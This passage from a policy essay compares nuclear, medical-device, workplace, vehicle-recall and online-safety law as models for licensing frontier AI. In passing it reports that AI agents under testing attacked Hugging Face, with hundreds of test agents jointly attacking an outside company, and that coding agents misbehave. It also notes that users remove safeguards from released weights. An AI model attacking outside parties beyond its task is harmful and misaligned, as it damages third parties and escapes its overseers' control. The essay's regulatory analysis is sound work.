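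The *Reactor Safety Study* put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. In March 1979, when American commercial reactors had run for a combined total of only several hundred years, about half the core melted at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. If the estimate had been right, the chance of a core melt within, say, 500 reactor-years would have been about 2.5%. The accident was a good reason to doubt the estimate, though one accident can't refute it.

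After the accident, the NRC's advisory committee proposed trial safety goals, and in 1986 the NRC adopted a final policy. Its main numerical objective is that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death. A similar 0.1% limit applies to cancer deaths from a plant's operation. If an American's yearly risk of dying in an accident is about 5 in 10,000, reactor accidents may add at most 5 in 10 million.

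The advisory committee had also proposed a goal of no more than one large-scale fuel melt per 10,000 reactor-years. At that rate, a melt would need to have less than a 1 in 200 chance of killing any given neighbor to meet the individual limit (0.0000005 ÷ 0.0001 = 0.005). A strong containment building makes that plausible. The committee wanted goals for both preventing and containing accidents because it thought nobody could show, with very high confidence, that melts were much rarer than one per 10,000 reactor-years, even with known physics and decades of data on pumps and valves.

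Critics questioned the reliability of these risk calculations. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) compared two Tennessee plants, Sequoyah and Watts Bar, which had the same design and the same owner. Analysts first calculated that Watts Bar was about 13 times as likely as Sequoyah to have an accident, then revised the figure to twice as likely. If estimates for nearly identical plants can differ that much, a regulator should hesitate to approve a plant just because its estimated risk falls slightly below a limit.

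The commission adopted its numerical goals 32 years after the statute and never made them binding. They are a policy that influences its guidance and its decisions about whether upgrades are worth their cost. The legal test for a license is still reasonable assurance.

Regulators are again revising the requirements for showing reasonable assurance. A new set of rules, Part 53, is meant to suit many types of reactor, not only the water-cooled designs that dominate the industry. It was in the Code of Federal Regulations by July 2026, and an operating license under it still requires the same finding of reasonable assurance. While the commission was drafting Part 53, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) said a key question was how to meet that standard without the older requirements on siting, design and operation. The group was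 interested in using overall measures of risk, which would give probability estimates more weight.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to revise its regulations wholesale within 18 months, decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, and reconsider the assumption that even tiny doses of radiation do some harm. The order does not change the statutory phrase. A commission that accepts higher doses or less evidence can still say it has reasonable assurance, and under the 1989 decision a court would probably defer to its technical judgment.

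### Safety as a balance of benefit and risk

Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) broad authority over medical devices in 1976, after doctors had linked the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, to serious infections and several deaths. The statute, section 360c of title 21 of the US Code, sorts devices by how much regulation it takes to provide "reasonable assurance" that they are safe and effective:

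- **Class I**, such as elastic bandages, needs only general controls, including rules on labeling and manufacturing.
- **Class II**, such as powered wheelchairs, also needs special controls, such as performance standards.
- **Class III**, such as replacement heart valves, generally needs the FDA's approval before sale, because the other controls aren't enough and the device supports life or could pose an unreasonable risk.

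Safety means something different in medical device law than in nuclear law. In *Maine Yankee* (1973), the nuclear regulator refused to weigh a plant's benefits when judging its safety, reasoning that a plant "is no safer because it is needed". The device statute requires the FDA to weigh benefits against risks. Under the FDA's rule (21 C.F.R. § 860.7), there is reasonable assurance of safety when valid scientific evidence shows that a device's probable benefits to health outweigh its probable risks. The evidence must also demonstrate "the absence of unreasonable risk" when people use the device as intended.

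A very dangerous device can pass this test. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court gave the example of a heart pump for children with failing hearts. The FDA had approved it under a special procedure for rare conditions, although fewer than half of the children who used it survived. Their prospects without the pump were presumably worse.

Under the FRONTIER Act's benchmark, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is closer to the device standard than to the nuclear one. But a patient who accepts a risky heart pump is usually the person it might save, whereas an AI model may help cause a pandemic that kills people who did not benefit from the model.

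Section 860.7 is also unusually clear about what counts as evidence. The FDA accepts well-controlled trials, partially controlled studies, well-documented case histories by qualified experts, and reports of significant human experience with a device already on sale. It doesn't count isolated case reports or unsubstantiated opinions in a device's favor, but it may use them to identify a device that needs a closer look. This asymmetry is sensible. A similar rule for frontier AI would let a regulator act on one convincing demonstration that a safeguard fails, but would stop a developer from relying on its executives' confidence as evidence of safety.

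The manufacturer carries the burden of proof. The FDA must refuse approval if there is "a lack of a showing of reasonable assurance" that a class III device is safe. The agency defined this standard much faster than the nuclear one was defined, issuing its evidence rule in 1978, two years after the statute. Applying the standard to the devices that needed it took far longer than defining it.

### Why most devices are compared with older ones

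Thousands of devices were already on sale in 1976, and Congress let them stay on the market until the FDA could review them. Requiring full approval only for new competitors would have given the makers of old devices a monopoly, so Congress also let companies sell a new device if it was "substantially equivalent" to one on the market. The new device must have the same intended use as the older one. It must also have the same technological characteristics, or differences that raise no new kind of safety question and leave it as safe and effective as the older one.

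Most devices that the FDA reviews take this route, known as 510(k) clearance. In 2005, according to *Riegel*, the agency cleared 3,148 devices this way and gave full approval to 32. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court noted that the clearance process was "focused on equivalence, not safety" and reported that it took the FDA an average of 20 hours, compared with 1,200 for a full review.

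The FDA cleared the ASR XL, an all-metal artificial hip sold by the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary DePuy, without requiring a clinical trial. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013), Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the comparisons behind the decision back through 95 devices and more than five decades. Some of those devices were hips that surgeons had stopped using because too many patients needed them replaced. DePuy recalled its ASR hips in August 2010, after selling about 93,000 worldwide. Roughly one in eight ASR XL patients had needed another operation within five years.

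Each comparison in the chain may have looked reasonable, but nobody had to establish that the first hip implant was safe or assess all the later changes together. AI developers run the same risk when they judge each model against the previous one. The FDA didn't require full approval for this type of hip implant until 2016, forty years after Congress passed the statute.

In 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, concluded that the 510(k) process could not be made into a test of safety as long as it was based on equivalence to existing devices, and recommended replacing it. The FDA disagreed. Its position has some merit, since thousands of trials of slightly altered wheelchairs would delay useful products, and doctors would learn little from them. The agency can also ask for clinical data when a comparison isn't enough. Relying on equivalence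 is much harder to defend for an implant with a new design, because its failure may go unnoticed for years.

The two routes also differ in how much they protect manufacturers from lawsuits. *Riegel* bars most state-law claims that a fully approved device was unsafe, while *Lohr* lets many such claims proceed against a device that was only cleared. If Congress ever required approval for AI models, developers would probably ask for similar protection from state-law claims in return.

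### Whether a frontier model can be licensed like a reactor

The two-stage permission in *Power Reactor* is the easiest idea to borrow. A licensing law could require modest assurance of safety before training and much more before release, with the developer bearing the risk that release is refused. This would ease SB 1047's original problem of certifying a model that doesn't exist yet. But Douglas's worry about momentum would then apply, since a company that had spent billions on a model would press hard for permission to sell it.

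But a half-built reactor contains no nuclear fuel, whereas a model can do damage before it is finished. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were being tested. AI licensing would need to cover testing as well, perhaps with a separate license like the one nuclear rules allow for trials at no more than 1% of full power.

The lack of failure data is a weaker objection to licensing AI than it seems, because the Atomic Energy Commission also lacked such data when it approved reactors. The Commission assumed that something would go badly wrong and asked what would limit the harm. An AI regulator could likewise assume that a model's safeguards fail, then ask how many people have access, how quickly the developer would notice misuse, and whether the developer could shut the model off. Restricting a dangerous ability to a few hundred vetted users would limit the harm from a failure,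 somewhat as a containment building does.

A larger difference is that people assessing a nuclear plant can rely on known physics. The designers of the Lake Erie reactor could calculate that its steel shield would contain an explosion equal to 1,000 pounds of TNT, a larger blast than any the testifying experts thought likely. Geologists at North Anna could date crystals because potassium decays at a known rate. AI developers have no equation for how much additional training will let a model design a pathogen, so they can't calculate a safety margin in the same way. They can set one by judgment, for example by restricting a model well before its test scores reach a dangerous level, but the margin may be too small if the next model improves more than they expected.

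The nuclear goals wouldn't transfer well to AI either, because they limit the risk to individuals who live near a plant. If a law allowed an AI model to add 5 in 10 million to each American's yearly risk of death, it would allow 170 expected deaths a year across 340 million people. A model with a 1 in 6,000 yearly chance of causing a pandemic that killed a million Americans would stay within that limit. Few people would call that acceptable, and with ten such models the yearly chance would rise to about 1 in 600. The nuclear advisory committee anticipated part of this problem in 1980, when it proposed separate limits on total deaths and extra weight for accidents that kill many people at once. Those limits would matter far more for AI than the limit on individual risk.

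The device standard has a different weakness. It judges safety by intended use. A heart valve has one purpose, and a trial can show how well it works in patients who need it. A general-purpose model has no such single purpose, and the worst harms would come from uses that its developer prohibits. If Congress copied section 860.7 word for word, a developer could say its model was not for making weapons and argue that the test did not cover the risk of a biological attack. A workable version would have to cover foreseeable misuse, as the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill does.

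Device law is more helpful on updates. A frontier model changes so often that a license for one fixed version would be of little use. Since December 2022, the FDA has had explicit statutory authority to approve a device together with a plan for future changes, so the manufacturer doesn't need new permission for each one. The company in the worm case could have submitted such a plan, with a full retest after every patch as a condition.

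Malicious users are the hardest part of the analogy, but both fields have rules that address them. Since 2023, makers of internet-connected medical devices have had to maintain processes that provide "reasonable assurance" of cybersecurity. Nuclear plants must defend against a specified kind of attacker, including armed groups and disloyal employees, and regulators test these defenses with mock assaults. The rules don't require a reactor's design to withstand an attack by a foreign enemy, because that defense is the government's job.

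Unlike a nuclear plant's attackers, who have to get past guards and fences, a model's attackers can be paying customers who make thousands of attempts from home. Still, a frontier law could copy the nuclear practice of specifying the attacker. It might require reasonable assurance that a model gives no serious help to someone with a biology degree, $50,000 and six months of free time. Testers could recruit people who fit that description and measure how far they get. Legislators would also have to decide whether developers must protect their models from foreign intelligence services, which might steal the weights no matter how careful the company is.

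## Safety duties in industries without prior approval

A British factory owner can switch on a new machine, and an American carmaker can sell a new model, without first convincing an official that it is safe. Most industries work this way. The law imposes a safety duty, and inspections, accidents or complaints later show whether companies have met it. Most American proposals for frontier AI resemble this approach more than nuclear licensing, so the record of these duties in other industries is a fair guide to what an AI duty might achieve.

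### British workplaces and the burden of proof

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires British employers to protect their workers (section 2) and anyone else their business might endanger (section 3). Both duties apply "so far as is reasonably practicable", as the trade magazine SHP (2023) explains. A breach is a crime even if nobody gets hurt. The Health and Safety Executive, which enforces much of the act, cites a 1993 ruling that "risk" in section 3 means the possibility of danger.

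The leading case on "reasonably practicable", *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), predates the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. It concerned whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. Lord Justice Asquith reasoned that the owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and could leave out a precaution only if that burden was in "gross disproportion" to the risk. Under Hand's formula, by contrast, a precaution is optional as soon as its burden exceeds the expected harm it would prevent.

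HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* shows how much difference this makes. A chemical plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340, and it will run for 25 years. HSE values each prevented death at £1,336,800, in 2003 prices:

20 × £1,336,800 × 0.00001 × 25 = £6,684

With the injuries included, the benefit of eliminating the risk is £9,283. HSE multiplies this by a "disproportion factor", which it thinks is unlikely to exceed 10 here, and concludes that the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000. The company would therefore probably have to pay for a £50,000 safeguard in Britain, though not under Hand's formula.

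HSE admits that the courts have never said which factors make a precaution's cost grossly disproportionate to its benefit. It believes that the greater the risk, the further cost should have to exceed benefit before the disproportion is gross, and that one accident killing ten people should weigh more than ten accidents killing one each. It won't consider whether a company can afford a precaution.

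Section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires the accused to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. English courts generally require this proof on the balance of probabilities. In 1975 a member of Parliament asked the government to return the burden of proof to the prosecution. The minister, Harold Walker, refused. He answered, in Hansard's *Health and Safety Breaches (Proof)*, that defendants would already have considered which precautions were practicable, because the duty required them to.

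The combination would change the result in the worm case if a similar duty covered ruined scanners. (The act protects health and safety, so ruined scanners alone wouldn't count.) The missing retest would have cost $4.1 million, and the three estimates of its value were $50 million, $500,000 and $5,000. Under Hand's formula, the company was excused on two of the three estimates. With a disproportion factor of 10, the most it might have to spend rises to $500 million, $5 million or $50,000, so two of the three estimates would now oblige it to run the test. If the experts can't agree on an estimate, the company has failed to prove its excuse. HSE would also question the $4 million of lost sales included in the retest's cost, since it doesn't let companies count income that a delay merely postpones.

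Ignorance therefore counts against the company, much as it would under a strict reading of "reasonable assurance". The two standards differ, because an employer who proves that nothing more was reasonably practicable hasn't proved that the workplace is safe. Walker's reasoning applies fairly well to AI developers, since they hold nearly all the evidence about their models. But convicting a company because evidence is missing is harsh, so a legislature that copied section 40 might prefer to use it with civil penalties.

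In everyday cases, HSE's staff seldom need to calculate anything because they mostly compare an employer's precautions with accepted good practice. An employer can't use a cost-benefit analysis to avoid good practice unless the employer's alternative works at least as well. HSE warns, as Hand did in *The T.J. Hooper*, that a practice everyone follows may still not be good enough.

Elliott and Appleby, in *Legislation and proportionality*, report that deaths at work fell from more than 650 a year when the act became law to fewer than 200. They accept that other trends contributed, and the decline of coal mining and heavy industry must explain much of the fall.

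### Cars that makers certify themselves

American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. By statute, a company may not issue the certificate if it would have reason to know, using reasonable care, that the certificate is false. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve cars before they are sold. It buys some new cars and tests them, and it investigates complaints and crashes.

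A car can meet every standard and still be dangerous, so the law also covers defects that create an unreasonable risk of accidents, or of death or injury in one. Manufacturers usually start recalls themselves, according to FOX Business' *Ford shatters decade-old recall record with 152 safety alerts issued this year*, but NHTSA can order one. If the company refuses, the government has to prove the defect in court. The D.C. Circuit made this easier in *United States v. General Motors* (1975), a case about truck wheels that broke, often because owners had overloaded their trucks. The court held that a significant number of failures can prove a defect without an engineering explanation, and that failures caused by foreseeable abuse count. Both points would be useful in AI law, where developers often can't explain why a safeguard failed and users often abuse the product on purpose.

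The Takata airbag recall, the largest in American history, shows how slowly the system can work. Takata used an explosive propellant that could degrade after years of heat and humidity and then burn too fast, causing the airbag's metal inflator to burst and throw fragments at the driver. Honda recalled about 4,000 cars in 2008, and the first known American deaths followed in 2009. NHTSA looked into Honda's response and closed its inquiry in 2010 without demanding a wider recall.

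More inflators burst, and in 2015 Takata finally declared tens of millions of them defective. That November it agreed to a consent order with NHTSA. The order created an independent monitor, and carmakers submitted monthly figures on their efforts to reach owners, according to NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates*. In 2017 Takata pleaded guilty to fraud for giving carmakers false test data. The recalls eventually covered about 67 million inflators, and the ruptures killed at least 28 people in the United States.

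When carmakers certified their vehicles, they had relied partly on a supplier that was lying to them. Federal crash tests use new cars, so they couldn't have revealed a fault that took years of humid summers to develop. NHTSA learned of the fault from injuries and deaths, and then needed several years to see the pattern.

In 2025 manufacturers issued 891 vehicle recalls covering 29.3 million vehicles, according to NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026). NHTSA classes 102 of these as "influenced", apparently meaning that its own inquiries prompted them. They made up 11% of the recalls but covered 14.8 million vehicles, about half the total. The average influenced recall was roughly eight times as large as the average recall that a manufacturer started on its own. This may be because NHTSA concentrates on widespread faults, but it also suggests that manufacturers are more willing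 to volunteer small recalls than expensive ones.

Many recalled vehicles go unrepaired. For recalls begun in 2024, the average completion rate was 73.4%. Over-the-air software updates make repairs easier, and in 2025 manufacturers used them for all or part of the fix in recalls covering about 4.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's count also includes recalls of automated driving systems from Waymo, Zoox and others, so regulators already have some experience of recalling AI.

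### Hazards that American employers must recognize

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 has a general duty clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of "recognized hazards that are causing or likely to cause death or serious physical harm". Mondaq's *OSHA's Proposed General Duty Clause Modifications* explains that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can rely on the clause only if none of its specific standards covers the hazard. The agency must then establish four things:

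1. employees were exposed to the hazard;
2. the hazard was a recognized one;
3. it was likely to cause death or serious physical harm;
4. a feasible and useful precaution existed.

A British employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more, whereas in the United States OSHA has to identify the missing precaution and show that it would have worked. OSHA can fail to do this even for a hazard as familiar as heat. In 2019, the commission that hears employers' appeals threw out a citation over a roofer's death in hot weather, partly because OSHA hadn't proved that a feasible precaution would have reduced the danger.

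Many cases begin with an injury. Construction Owners' *OSHA Proposal Targets Protections for Inherently Risky Jobs* mentions citations against a Broadway production after accidents in its aerial scenes, and against the makers of the film *Rust* after a loaded prop gun killed a crew member. *SeaWorld v. Perez* (2014) followed a killer whale's fatal attack on a trainer. The D.C. Circuit upheld an order requiring SeaWorld to protect trainers from close contact with the whales during shows. SeaWorld's own safety training and incident reports helped prove that it had recognized the danger.

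An AI developer that lists a danger in its safety protocol would likewise find it hard to deny recognizing that danger. If it never looked for the danger, an agency would have to prove that the rest of the industry knew of it. Before July 2026, lawyers could have argued about whether hundreds of test agents jointly attacking an outside company was a recognized hazard, but no frontier developer could dispute that now. The clause usually comes to cover a new danger after an accident makes the danger impossible to ignore. That is tolerable when the first accident injures one person, but not when it could injure many.

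Judge Brett Kavanaugh dissented in *SeaWorld*, arguing that the clause did not let OSHA regulate hazards that arise from the normal activities of a sport or show. In July 2025, OSHA proposed to adopt much of his position, according to Jenner & Block's *OSHA's Deregulatory Agenda Takes Shape*. The law firm Pillsbury notes that employers would still have to make reasonable efforts to control a hazard without changing the nature of the activity. The proposal lists live entertainment, animal handling and professional sports, but The Regulatory Review's *Proposed OSHA Rule Is Dangerous for Workers and the Law* points out that the list is "non-exhaustive".

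Under British law, the Health and Safety Executive similarly accepts that, in rare cases, it can't reject a dangerous design if the essence of the business depends on it. It can then only require the company to make the design as safe as is reasonably practicable. Developers could make the same argument for the general ability of frontier models, which is their riskiest feature but also what customers pay for. A legislature that wanted courts to judge the decision to release a model, as well as the safeguards around it, would need to write that into the duty.

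### Online platforms and Ofcom's codes

The UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* is probably the closest existing law to a duty of care for AI developers, since it is also meant to make technology companies limit what their users do. Section 10 requires services that host users' content to take "proportionate measures" to keep people from encountering the most serious kinds of illegal content, and to manage the risk that criminals will use the service. Whether a measure is proportionate depends partly on the company's risk assessment and partly on its size and capacity.

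A small forum endangers fewer people than Facebook does, so it makes sense to expect less of it. But small frontier developers can endanger as many people as large ones, so HSE's refusal to consider what a company can afford is a better model for regulating them.

Ofcom, the communications regulator, issues codes of practice that show companies what "proportionate" means. Under section 49 of the act, a company that adopts a code's relevant measures counts as complying with the duty. A company may use other measures, but then Ofcom has to assess whether they are adequate. The protection for following a code is stronger than the rebuttable presumption that California removed from SB 813, because nobody can overcome it by showing that the code was too weak.

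The codes give companies certainty, but a company that has adopted every measure has no legal reason under these duties to do more until Ofcom revises the code. On November 16, 2026, Ofcom announced new measures against child sexual abuse material, after AI had made such images much easier to produce. IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026) reports that the measures should take effect in early 2027 if Parliament approves. Frontier developers might release several generations of models in the time it takes to revise a code.

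Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but it has collected little of what it has imposed. Its online safety director reported 31 fines against 11 providers, totaling over £7 million, in an October 6 letter to a House of Lords committee (Griffiths 2026, *Online Safety Act*). Two providers had paid a combined £135,000, less than 2% of the total. Most early cases involved small foreign services with no British assets to seize.

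Unpaid fines can still change behavior. Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told members of Parliament that two of the nonpaying companies, both pornography providers, had introduced effective age checks and another four had blocked British users, according to LBC's *Tech firms have paid just two of 11 online safety fines* (2026). Three services remained available and had not addressed the risks. Ofcom separately fined four more pornography providers a total of £875,000, and all their sites now block British users (Cybernews' *Ofcom hits porn sites with $1.1M in fines over age verification failures* gives the individual amounts).

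Blocking British users from a website prevents the harm that concerns Ofcom, because it occurs when a British child opens the page. Blocking a country's users from a frontier AI model would protect that country much less, since a worm written with the model elsewhere can still shut down its hospitals.

Ofcom can also ask a court to block a service or cut off its income, but only while the service is breaking its duties. Griffiths suggested that Parliament make an unpaid fine sufficient grounds for such an order, and consider letting Ofcom itself order urgent interim action, since a court-led process can't be especially fast. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill differ on the same question.

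So far the law hasn't measurably reduced children's overall exposure to harmful content. Nation.Cymru's *Online safety laws has so far not helped protect children in UK* quotes Ofcom's finding of "no significant change" in the proportion of children who encountered it in the first nine months after the child safety duties took effect in July 2025. Nine months is a short period, and the review ended before Ofcom put more pressure on the biggest platforms in spring 2026. Eastern Eye's *Ofcom raises concerns over social media algorithms* reports that exposure fell on some services, including YouTube. Meta, TikTok and X are challenging Ofcom's powers in court, and a frontier developer with as much money could challenge an AI regulator's powers in the same way.

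Ofcom learned of the disappointing result by surveying children aged 8 to 17 about what they had seen, but an AI regulator could not use a survey to find out whether the risk of a pandemic had fallen.

### Which of the conditions for later checking frontier AI meets

Checking after release works when somebody notices a fault and can correct it before it does too much damage. Frontier AI meets these conditions unevenly.

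Frontier AI has few inspectors, and the evaluators inside American laboratories are there at the companies' invitation. Hiring more inspectors would help only partly, because they would often have to argue from first principles about how much testing is enough. An inspector from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, by contrast, can compare a machine's guard with published good practice.

Data on AI incidents are also scarce. Investigators can examine a wrecked car and its airbag after a crash, but a criminal who used a model has good reason to hide that. The developer may have the only record, so officials depend heavily on what the law requires it to report.

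Safety duties without prior approval depend on harms small enough to learn from, which catastrophic risk doesn't provide. If a defect causes 1 in 100,000 cars to fail each year and 2 million such cars are on the road, about 20 will fail every year. Investigators can find the pattern, and most owners will never be hurt. By contrast, a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a pandemic has a 0.999^10, or about 99%, chance of going ten years without causing one. A decade of safe operation would therefore do little to distinguish it from a perfectly safe model.

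Other AI risks are more like car defects. Chatbots harm people one at a time, and coding agents misbehave often enough for developers to measure it. The attack on Hugging Face was serious, but the company could still report it and METR could study the evidence. A duty modeled on car or workplace safety law could work reasonably well for these harms. It might also reduce the danger of a catastrophic cyberattack, if small attacks exploit the same weaknesses as large ones. There is less reason to expect that an engineered pandemic would be preceded by small accidents from which developers could learn.

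Developers that host their own models can recall them more effectively than carmakers can recall cars, because they can patch or withdraw a model for every customer at once, without waiting for owners to visit a dealer. Anthropic's suspension of its most advanced models in June showed that a government can make a developer withdraw a model, though withdrawal can't undo what a user has already learned or built.

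Nothing comparable to a product recall exists for released model weights, because every copy already downloaded still works. Recalls depend heavily on finding the owners. In NHTSA's figures, completion rates are lower for tires and child seats than for vehicles, mainly because states register vehicles and manufacturers can look up who has them. Nobody keeps a register of people who download a model. Even a complete register wouldn't solve the problem, because criminals, unlike most car owners, would want to keep the version that still helps them.

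A legislature could require developers to host a model for some months before publishing its weights, so that they could gather incident data while they could still withdraw the model. That would catch some faults, but not those that appear only when users remove the safeguards, which they can't do until they have the weights. Experts would therefore also have to test the model with its safeguards removed before publication.
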